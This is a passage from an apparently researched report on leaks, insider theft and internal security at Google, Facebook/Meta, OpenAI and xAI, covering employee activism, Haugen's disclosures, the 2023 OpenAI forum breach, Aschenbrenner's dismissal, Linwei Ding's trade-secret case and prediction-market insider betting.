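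Later that month Google fired four engineers, accusing them of systematically searching for material outside their jobs. They said they had been campaigning against the company's work for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and denied breaking its data rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, said she had only typed "CBP" and "GCP" (Google's cloud service) into an intranet open to all staff. Activists called this kind of research "internal journalism" and had used it in their campaigns against the Pentagon and China projects.

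Gallagher and Bergen report that executives wanted to take such tools away from activists they believed were acting in bad faith, and that Google's cloud business had to convince customers it could keep their secrets. Employee activism and the needs of the cloud business are therefore both reported causes of the document rules, and leaks were at most a contributing cause.

Nobody outside Google knows whether leaks declined afterwards, but accounts of the meetings kept leaking. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*, quotes employees who complained that a new AI system for handling their questions made it easy for executives to avoid difficult ones. Some former staff think the company lost more than it gained. David Kiferbaum, who worked there from 2015 to 2023, argues in *How Google Blew Up Its Open Culture and Compromised Its Product* (2024) that once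 hard questions became unwelcome, the products got worse, most visibly in the problems with its Gemini AI model. This is his own interpretation, and products also fail at companies with open cultures.

### Facebook

Facebook told recruits that one of its values was "Be Open". Until about 2016 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, shared sensitive information with the whole staff every week, and it rarely leaked. A session from July 2019 leaked to The Verge, which published it in full. Zuckerberg responded by streaming the next meeting to the public. In 2020 he moved to curb internal arguments about politics.

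Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 led to much larger changes. Haugen, a product manager who had worked on protecting elections, left Facebook that year with thousands of pages from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook. The documents were available on that network, according to an excerpt of The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen took thousands of Facebook documents*. She gave material to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and sought federal whistleblower protection. On 14 September the Journal reported the company's own finding that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

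Four weeks later, on 12 October, Facebook told staff that it would limit who could see discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. The engineering director who announced the change cited "an increase in the number of Integrity-related leaks in recent months" (Smith, 2021, *Facebook makes internal forums private amid leaking scandal*). "Integrity" was Facebook's name for the division that worked on making its platforms safer. The company also said in a statement that leaks hurt morale, could put employees at risk and led outsiders to misunderstand complex work (Fox Business, *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*).

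A new system called the Integrity Umbrella automatically admitted people on a master list to the closed groups, while everyone else had to ask. The list included a little over 6,000 Integrity staff, plus people from related departments, in a company of 68,000. Employees soon pointed out that the system would not have stopped Haugen, who was working in Integrity when she collected the documents. Limiting access does leave fewer suspects after a leak, but that helps only if someone investigates.

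Heath (2021), in *Meta goes into lockdown*, found that the caution had spread to research at Facebook, by then renamed Meta. Ten of 70 talks already approved for an internal research summit went through a second review for leak risk. Lawyers and communications staff withdrew two of them, including one on how to cope as a researcher when your employer is always in the news.

Andrew Bosworth, one of Zuckerberg's closest colleagues, made the executives' case in a post to staff on 20 October. He wrote that in a company that size, readers often lack the background to understand the posts they find, so employees have to write every post as if for strangers. In a closed group, he argued, they can speak more freely. Without such groups, he warned, "everything is open but nobody is talking". Most of the employees who commented on the closure of the Integrity groups disapproved. One senior engineer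 thought it would leave the rest of the company even less aware of safety problems, and another predicted "more leaks from disillusioned employees".

Facebook hedged about the cause of the change. Its spokesman said the company had been planning it for months, and Bosworth denied that it was a response to any specific leak. Still, its engineering director had blamed several months of leaks. The spokesman and Bosworth could both be right, since Haugen's leaks were only the most damaging of these.

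An email that Zuckerberg sent to senior executives on 15 September 2021, the day after the Instagram story, is better evidence of his thinking about the research than a public statement. He wrote that "recent events" had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such harms at all and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes the email, which became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico.

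Javier Olivan, then a vice president, replied that "leaks suck, and will continue to happen", but that trying to understand the problems was still the responsible thing to do. Another executive set out options, from putting sensitive research under central control to disbanding the teams that did it. Executives recommended central control. This is the strongest evidence of cause at any of the three companies, because Zuckerberg was writing in confidence and had no audience to persuade. It concerns only the research, not the discussion groups.

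Accounts differ on what happened to the research afterwards. Jason Sattizahn, who studied safety in Meta's virtual reality products, told the Senate in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that, with rare exceptions, company lawyers had reviewed and edited every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. His colleague Cayce Savage said in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) that managers and a lawyer had told her the new process was meant to "protect" researchers if their work leaked. Meta replied that its lawyers never edit results, that the changes were meant to make research accurate, and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage answered that a study could be approved but never carried out, as happened with one of hers.

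Disclosures continued despite the restrictions. Sattizahn and Savage were among six current and former employees who gave Congress thousands of pages, much of it about the legal review. Ordinary leaks also continued. In early 2025, Zuckerberg complained to staff that "everything I say leaks", and shortly afterward Meta dismissed about 20 people for leaking, as Gazetteer SF reported.

### What suited each company

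Apple's methods worked best on physical objects that guards could count, and most of its secrets only had to be kept until a product went on sale. An employee who kept quiet for a year therefore lost little. The disputes at Google and Facebook were about the companies' conduct, so there was no set date after which employees could speak freely.

Staff also judged the rules by what their companies had promised them. People who join Apple expect silos, but Google had advertised its transparency to recruits as late as 2015. When it told employees to open only what they needed, an engineering manager wrote that the policy "denies us a form of trust and respect". The need-to-know rule, which is routine at Apple, became a grievance at Google, and research on insiders suggests that grievances also create security risks.

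Facebook restricted access to the subjects that had leaked. Those leaks were about harm to users, so the restrictions closed off the work other teams most needed to see to build safer products. Restricting access by subject can still seem moderate, because most of the company carries on as before. Zuckerberg's remark about Apple suggests a further risk, that a company will decide it is safer not to find out whether its products harm users.

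An AI company has secrets of all these kinds. It can guard model weights much as Apple guarded its metal backs. A chief executive's fortnightly talk to staff is as exposed to leaks as Google's TGIF meetings were, and research into a model's dangers can come under the same pressure as Facebook's research on teenagers.

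## 2022 to 2024: OpenAI's breached staff forum and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how its AI technologies worked. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach in July 2024. By then the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned the board that the company's security was poor.

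### The breach of the staff forum

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the New York Times report that revealed the breach, citing two people familiar with it. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI therefore appears to have lost no model weights or source code. The stolen discussions may have included algorithmic secrets, but neither the company nor the Times has said what was in them, so outsiders can't tell whether the hacker learned any usable methods.

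It is also unclear how the hacker got in. This would be a case of a compromised insider if they took over an employee's account, but an ordinary break-in if they exploited a software flaw. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, the company said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", which could mean either.

Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't call the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They took the hacker for a private person, knew of no link to any foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security.

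The first reason is common because data breach laws mostly protect people whose personal details a company holds. The second is weaker, because a private hacker can sell what they find to a government, and the FBI was better placed than a young software company to identify the hacker. Still, the models of the time were much less dangerous than the ones people feared would follow. As late as June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

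Some OpenAI employees, however, feared that China could steal the technology too, and they asked how seriously the company took security. Even so, the press did not report the incident for about fifteen months, although the company had announced it to the whole staff. The two people who described it to the press were leaking by any company's definition, but they were also telling the public about a security failure that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose.

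The only security change explicitly linked to the breach is the repair of the "underlying issue", which OpenAI did not describe. In spring 2024, more than a year after the breach and shortly before it became public, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee. Its members later included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The timing gives little reason to think the breach led to the committee. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said the company had been investing in security since well before ChatGPT, going back years.

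OpenAI could not respond to fears about China by refusing to employ Chinese nationals, because federal and California law forbid excluding people by nationality. Knight did not want to anyway. He said the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks".

### A memo to the board

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 describing the company's security as "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. By his account, he showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later there was "a major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

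Within days, Aschenbrenner said, the company's leaders made clear they were very unhappy, and human resources gave him an official warning. He recalled that the person who gave it told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted that he had probably not been very diplomatic.

The dates make it doubtful that the "major security incident" was the forum breach, as many readers have assumed. The Times, too, wrote that Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI dismissed him just before his equity "cliff", when a new employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If so, he probably joined after April 2023, when OpenAI had already told its staff about the breach, and he could hardly have written an internal memo a few weeks before the breach happened. According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an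 item previously linked at that point was also not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times may have treated two separate events as one, in which case OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that nobody has publicly described.

The memo may have had some effect. Aschenbrenner said that "apparently, the board hassled leadership about security", but he is an interested party, his account is second-hand, and he did not name any measure that followed. No other link between the memo and a security decision has been reported.

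OpenAI's board was part of the company and had the particular job of holding it to its mission. Patel made much the same point in the interview. Punishing an employee for telling directors about a weakness also closes off one of the few ways to raise such a warning without leaking it. Both points weigh against an argument OpenAI's leaders could make, that an employee who goes straight to directors undermines the managers responsible for fixing the problem.

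### The dismissal

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who worked on reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. They cited one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked. Most of what the public knows about Aschenbrenner's case comes from an interview he gave later.

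Aschenbrenner said the inquiry began when a lawyer took him aside for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, security and the government's role, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had done in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign it. Investigators then spoke to some of his colleagues, searched his digital records and found a document he had shared months earlier. If he has the order right, the document cannot have prompted the inquiry.

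OpenAI has not published its reasons for dismissing him. He said it gave him four, and he had an answer to each:

| Reason, as Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave it | His answer |
|---|---|
| He sent three outside researchers a document on preparedness, safety and security. It included a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human brain can, by 2027 or 2028. | Staff often asked outsiders for comments on safety ideas. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon. |
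| He already had a warning over the security memo, which made this a dismissal and not another warning. | The memo was therefore a major reason for his dismissal. |
| He was not forthcoming, because at first he did not say who had received the document. | He had forgotten. The document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. |
| He talked to outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. | He discussed this with many people in the field and thought company norms allowed it. |

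OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The blogger Zvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the company had not replied after more than a week, but cautioned that readers had heard only one side. In July a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

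The two accounts conflict on whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. Bourgeois may have meant that the document was the offence and the earlier warning only made the penalty heavier. But if the warning turned a reprimand into a dismissal, the memo did contribute to his dismissal. Either her statement was misleading or Aschenbrenner misreported what the company told him, and no published document shows which.

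OpenAI has a better case about the document than Aschenbrenner acknowledges. An employer cannot let each employee decide what is confidential. He removed the reference to the cluster, which shows he knew the original contained something sensitive. A rival might also learn more from an internal planning date than from a slogan in a public announcement. But he shared the document from his work email and did not try to hide it. If sharing drafts was as common as he says, OpenAI enforced a rule against him that it had not enforced against others.

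Aschenbrenner had financial reasons both to stay quiet and to speak out. He said he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that two months after losing his job, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which he later made the basis of a hedge fund. A reputation for having seen the danger early may have helped him afterwards.

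Neither OpenAI nor any published report has linked a new security rule at the company to the case. The dismissal itself probably changed behaviour, since researchers who had seen colleagues send drafts to outsiders now had reason to ask permission first. That would reduce careless disclosure, but also outside criticism of safety plans. In the week of the interview, current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protection, and many said they feared retaliation. The dismissals of October 2026 raised the same doubts about what counts as leaking.

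### Llama's weights and Google's memo

Meta lost control of some model weights soon after the OpenAI breach. On 24 February 2023 it announced Llama, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread. That person may have been an approved researcher, and so an insider in the broad sense, or may have got the weights from one.

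Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but it could not get the weights back. It said it would continue to give researchers access. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to download and use, including most businesses, even though its previous model's weights had recently leaked. The leak could have influenced that decision, because it showed that screening offers little protection once many people hold the same file, and because no disaster followed. But this is an inference from timing, and Meta gave other reasons. The Star reported that Meta's leaders thought the dangers of current AI were slim and that sharing code would help engineers everywhere find and fix problems. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg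 did discuss theft. He wrote that foreign spies could easily steal models small enough to fit on a thumb drive, so keeping them closed would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

The same leak was central to an internal Google essay that itself leaked. In spring 2023, Google engineer Luke Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. He wrote that within weeks of getting Llama's weights, hobbyists had adapted the model to follow instructions and made versions that ran on a laptop or even a phone. He thought Google should learn from and work with them. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the essay on 4 May, saying that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server.

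Sernau also considered secrecy a weak defence, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. Locking down documents does not prevent this. His essay contained more opinions and public facts than methods, so its publication embarrassed Google without obviously helping a rival to build anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, told The Verge that July that the essay was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions.

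Google became more secretive about AI research that spring, but not because of the leak. The Washington Post reported in May that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told researchers in February to hold back papers until their work had become products. That was before Sernau's essay leaked in May, and the Post linked the decision to competition from ChatGPT. Because Google was publishing less by summer, the leak could easily be mistaken for the cause.

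### The board dispute of November 2023

The public first learned of Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Journalists pieced together much of the story within hours. The day's briefings from The Information (2023) covered the announcement, plans for an all-hands meeting and a split among OpenAI's leaders over safety. The most complete account that evening was a timeline that Greg Brockman, the company's president, posted on the social network X under his own name. By the next morning, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quoted Brockman's statement that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". Much of what got out that weekend therefore came openly from OpenAI's leaders, and controls on staff access would not have stopped it.

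A disclosure about research came a few days later and was much less reliable. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery, an algorithm called Q-Star, that they thought could threaten humanity. Q-Star could reportedly solve simple mathematical problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. The Information had reported on the Q-Star work but not on the letter.

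After his return, Altman called the Q-Star reports "an unfortunate leak". BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a partial acknowledgement of the letter. He may have confirmed only that something about unreleased research had reached the press. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with AI safety. No public evidence shows that OpenAI changed its security because of the reports, even though they were the part of the affair closest to a trade secret.

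In 2023, OpenAI's directors decided that Altman was not telling them enough. Former director Helen Toner said in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By Aschenbrenner's account, the company's leaders reprimanded him, also in 2023, for giving directors information they had not asked for.

### Private records in court

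A lawsuit revealed far more about the dispute than leaks did. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, sued OpenAI over its move away from non-profit status, and his lawyers obtained records that executives had never meant to share.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a member of the board that dismissed Altman, described a 52-page memo he had prepared at the request of the independent directors. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had written a similar memo about Brockman.

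The precaution kept the memo about Altman out of the press for a while, but lawyers had saved copies, and it became an exhibit in the court case.

Secrecy may also have made the memo less accurate. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, including private texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. He said this had not occurred to him, and did not blame secrecy, but he could hardly have questioned many of Altman's colleagues without Altman finding out. By the time of the deposition he had come to see "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Her testimony supports the memo's main charge, but not independently,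 because she was the memo's main source.

Brockman's private journal was even more damaging. According to Fortune (2026), the judge quoted from it in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. In September 2017 Brockman had written of a chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk used the entries to argue that OpenAI's leaders had deceived him about staying a non-profit. OpenAI replied that he had quoted selectively, and it published a longer extract in which Altman hoped Musk would stay on the board. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Brockman said in court his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer questioned him about the 2017 entry. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed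 Musk's claims.

The records came out through a legal process that OpenAI could contest but not prevent, so this was not a leak. Some executives may respond by writing less down, which would leave boards and regulators with less to examine when something goes wrong. There is no public evidence that OpenAI changed its rules on private notes or messages because of the case.

The board dispute has only a tentative link to security at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's account of the lawyer's questions suggests that, by spring 2024, people investigating leaks also wanted to know who had supported Altman the previous November. If he is right, the dispute influenced whom the company chose to investigate. The evidence for that is one dismissed employee's recollection, and OpenAI has not described the interview.

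## 2022 to 2026: employees who took secrets or traded on them

Leopold Aschenbrenner said he shared a document with outsiders to get their comments. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal files during a period when he also founded a company in China. In September 2026, a judge sentenced him to almost a year in prison. Elon Musk's xAI has accused a former engineer of taking its secrets as he left for OpenAI. OpenAI has fired an employee, and a Google employee faces charges, over bets on events they allegedly knew about in advance.

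### What Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. The files described the technology Google uses to train its models: its own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

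Estimates of how much the former Google engineer took differ because they measure different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated only 105 of those documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than two thousand pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

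About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, sent Ding emails. They indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips, work very close to his job at Google. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and a company affiliated with the programme invested in return for a 7 per cent stake. A Zhisuan document that Ding sent to colleagues mentioned their experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The indictment alleges that he never told Google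 about either company.

### How Google missed it, and how it found out

Google had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged file transfers, ran software to detect data leaving its network, and compared where employees logged in with where they had last used their badges. It also limited network access for staff travelling to China. Ding avoided immediate detection by converting the material into another form before uploading it. The logs still recorded the uploads, but Google did not discover them until December 2023, nineteen months after the first.

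The badge check failed because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days that December while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Law's trial report identifies the colleague as one of Ding's former interns.

Google had a chance to uncover the whole theft earlier that month. On 2 December Ding uploaded more files from China to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything that came from his job. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the statement.

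Google discovered the theft after learning, on about 29 December, that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing the previous month as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. It also checked its cameras and saw the colleague using Ding's badge. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

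The search on 29 December used records that Google already had on 8 December, so the most serious mistake was probably accepting a signed assurance from someone the monitoring system had just caught. The indictment may also make Google's security look stronger than it was, since prosecutors had to show that the company had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

That requirement was central to Ding's defence. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. But the indictment alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work related to them. Both could be true, because prosecutors called only 105 of the 1,255 documents trade secrets. The defence's argument did not persuade the jury, but it gives companies a legal reason to limit access even if nothing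 has leaked, because the more people who can open a file, the harder it is to persuade a court that it was secret.

Google said it had cooperated with law enforcement, and it thanked the jury after the verdict. The court documents and trial reports describe Google's controls at the time of the theft but no rule it added because of Ding, so any link between this case and later restrictions at Google would be an inference from timing.

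### Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors cited his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he wrote that his product would help China match international levels of computing power.

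Ding had finished uploading the trade secrets by spring 2023, but most of the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that his download in December was part of the same crime and that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

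In June the judge refused to grant Ding a new trial but left the espionage question for later (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the Chinese government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. At most, he wrote, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

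The distinction between espionage and theft for gain mattered greatly for Ding because each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to ten. His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They cited Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria had also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

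On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

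The US government also acted against Ding's backers. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company and three related investment entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions did not depend on the espionage convictions, because the law behind them covers significant thefts of American trade secrets and people who benefit from them. They may deter funds that want American money more than Ding's sentence deters other engineers.

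### Ding and the earlier patterns of theft

Ding resembles the thieves in CERT's 2011 study in several ways. Like most of them, he stole from his own area of work while still employed. He began looking for work in China around the time of his first upload, and he lied when investigators questioned him. He took some files in the month before he resigned, but he took most of them earlier. A check of that month alone would have missed those, as happened when Google first questioned him.

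Ding is harder to fit into one of CERT's two types. He copied the files alone, like an "entitled independent", but he planned a competing business and brought in investors, like an "ambitious leader". If the judge was right about the start-up, "ambitious leader" describes Ding's plans better than his abilities.

The accounts of the trial mention no grievance, such as a refused raise or a quarrel. A prosecutor told the jury that Ding wanted more "than what his knowledge and experience could get him". Better treatment at work would probably not have stopped him. The most useful warning signs were his two outside roles, and Google could have learned of at least one from people who heard him pitch his company.

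### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok chatbot. In its complaint, xAI alleged that in July he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, then resigned a few days later after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he had sold about $7 million of its shares around the same time and later admitted taking files. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and was not a finding that Li stole anything.

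If xAI's account is right, Li took files shortly before resigning, as the thieves in CERT's cases often did. In that case, a review of departing employees' downloads would have been much more likely to catch him than to catch Ding.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI in a case involving eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI around the same time. It accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter had told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI three weeks to amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026).

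xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have looked into the facts before it sued, and OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) covers the order). The amended complaint relied more heavily on Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed that too and did not allow another attempt. In Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), her reasons are that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any.

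She also held that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Almost every job interview includes such a question, and a contrary ruling would have made it risky to hire anyone from a competitor. But her reasoning also makes it difficult for a company in xAI's position to support its claim, because the best evidence of what a rival asked for is likely to be in the rival's own messages, which the company usually cannot see until a court lets the case proceed.

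Lin ruled on whether xAI had described misconduct by OpenAI. She did not decide whether any of the eight had taken files, and her dismissals did not settle the separate suit against Li. Still, the dismissals suggest that AI companies cannot count on the courts to recover algorithmic secrets from a rival once a researcher has moved, which gives companies a reason to put more effort into controls before people leave. The reports on xAI's suits do not cover whether it has done so.

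### Bets on what the company will do next

An employee can trade on inside information without copying anything or finding a buyer for it. On prediction markets, people bet on questions such as whether a company will release a product by a certain date, and an employee who knows the date can win money from people who don't. Trades on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, are public, but the accounts are cryptocurrency wallets that need not show the owner's name. A big enough bet also leaks information, because it moves the price and gives reporters and rivals a hint of what is coming.

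Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who led the company's applications business, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets. A spokeswoman said that company policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. By her account, OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule, though Simo's message would also have warned other employees.

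The same report included an analysis by the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as possible insider trades around OpenAI events. The analysts looked at how old each account was, what it had traded before and how much it had bet. A new account that makes one large, correct bet just before an announcement looks more suspicious than a regular gambler who wins. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, for example, 13 wallets with no trading history bet about $309,000 in total on the right outcome.

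This method is better at finding trades to investigate than at proving who made them. It cannot distinguish an employee from an employee's friend, or from a stranger who opened an account after reading a rumour. In November 2023, two days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the owner of one flagged wallet bet that he would return as chief executive and made more than $16,000. By then newspapers were reporting talks about his return, so an outsider could reasonably have made the same bet. To estimate how many of the 77 were insiders, one would also need to know how often new accounts made similarly large bets and lost.

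In May 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee, alleging that the employee used inside information to make about $1.2 million on prediction markets. All Google employees could reportedly see the information, so a record of who had opened it would have given investigators a very long list of suspects. The trades and the movement of the winnings are likely to be more useful evidence in a case like this.

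Ding's lawyers argued that Google's documents were not really secret because so many employees had access to them. That argument looks weaker for someone accused of trading on inside information, since information available to every employee can still be unknown to the people on the other side of the bet.

CERT's theft patterns are of little use against employees who trade on secrets. These employees don't need to resign, so checks on departing staff may never apply, and they don't need to move files, so egress controls have nothing to block. Someone with no grievance and a good work record may still want the money. Google could show sensitive information to fewer people so that fewer could trade on it, but those with the earliest and best information would still have it. A ban on betting about one's own employer also covers those people, but a company can enforce it only if it can link a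 wallet to a person.

When Google told all its staff about Chrome long before launch, an employee who wanted to profit from the news would have had to find an interested reporter or rival. Employees can now profit from the same kind of knowledge by betting on prediction markets, without telling anyone.

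## 2024 to 2026: exit contracts, the right to warn and whistleblower law

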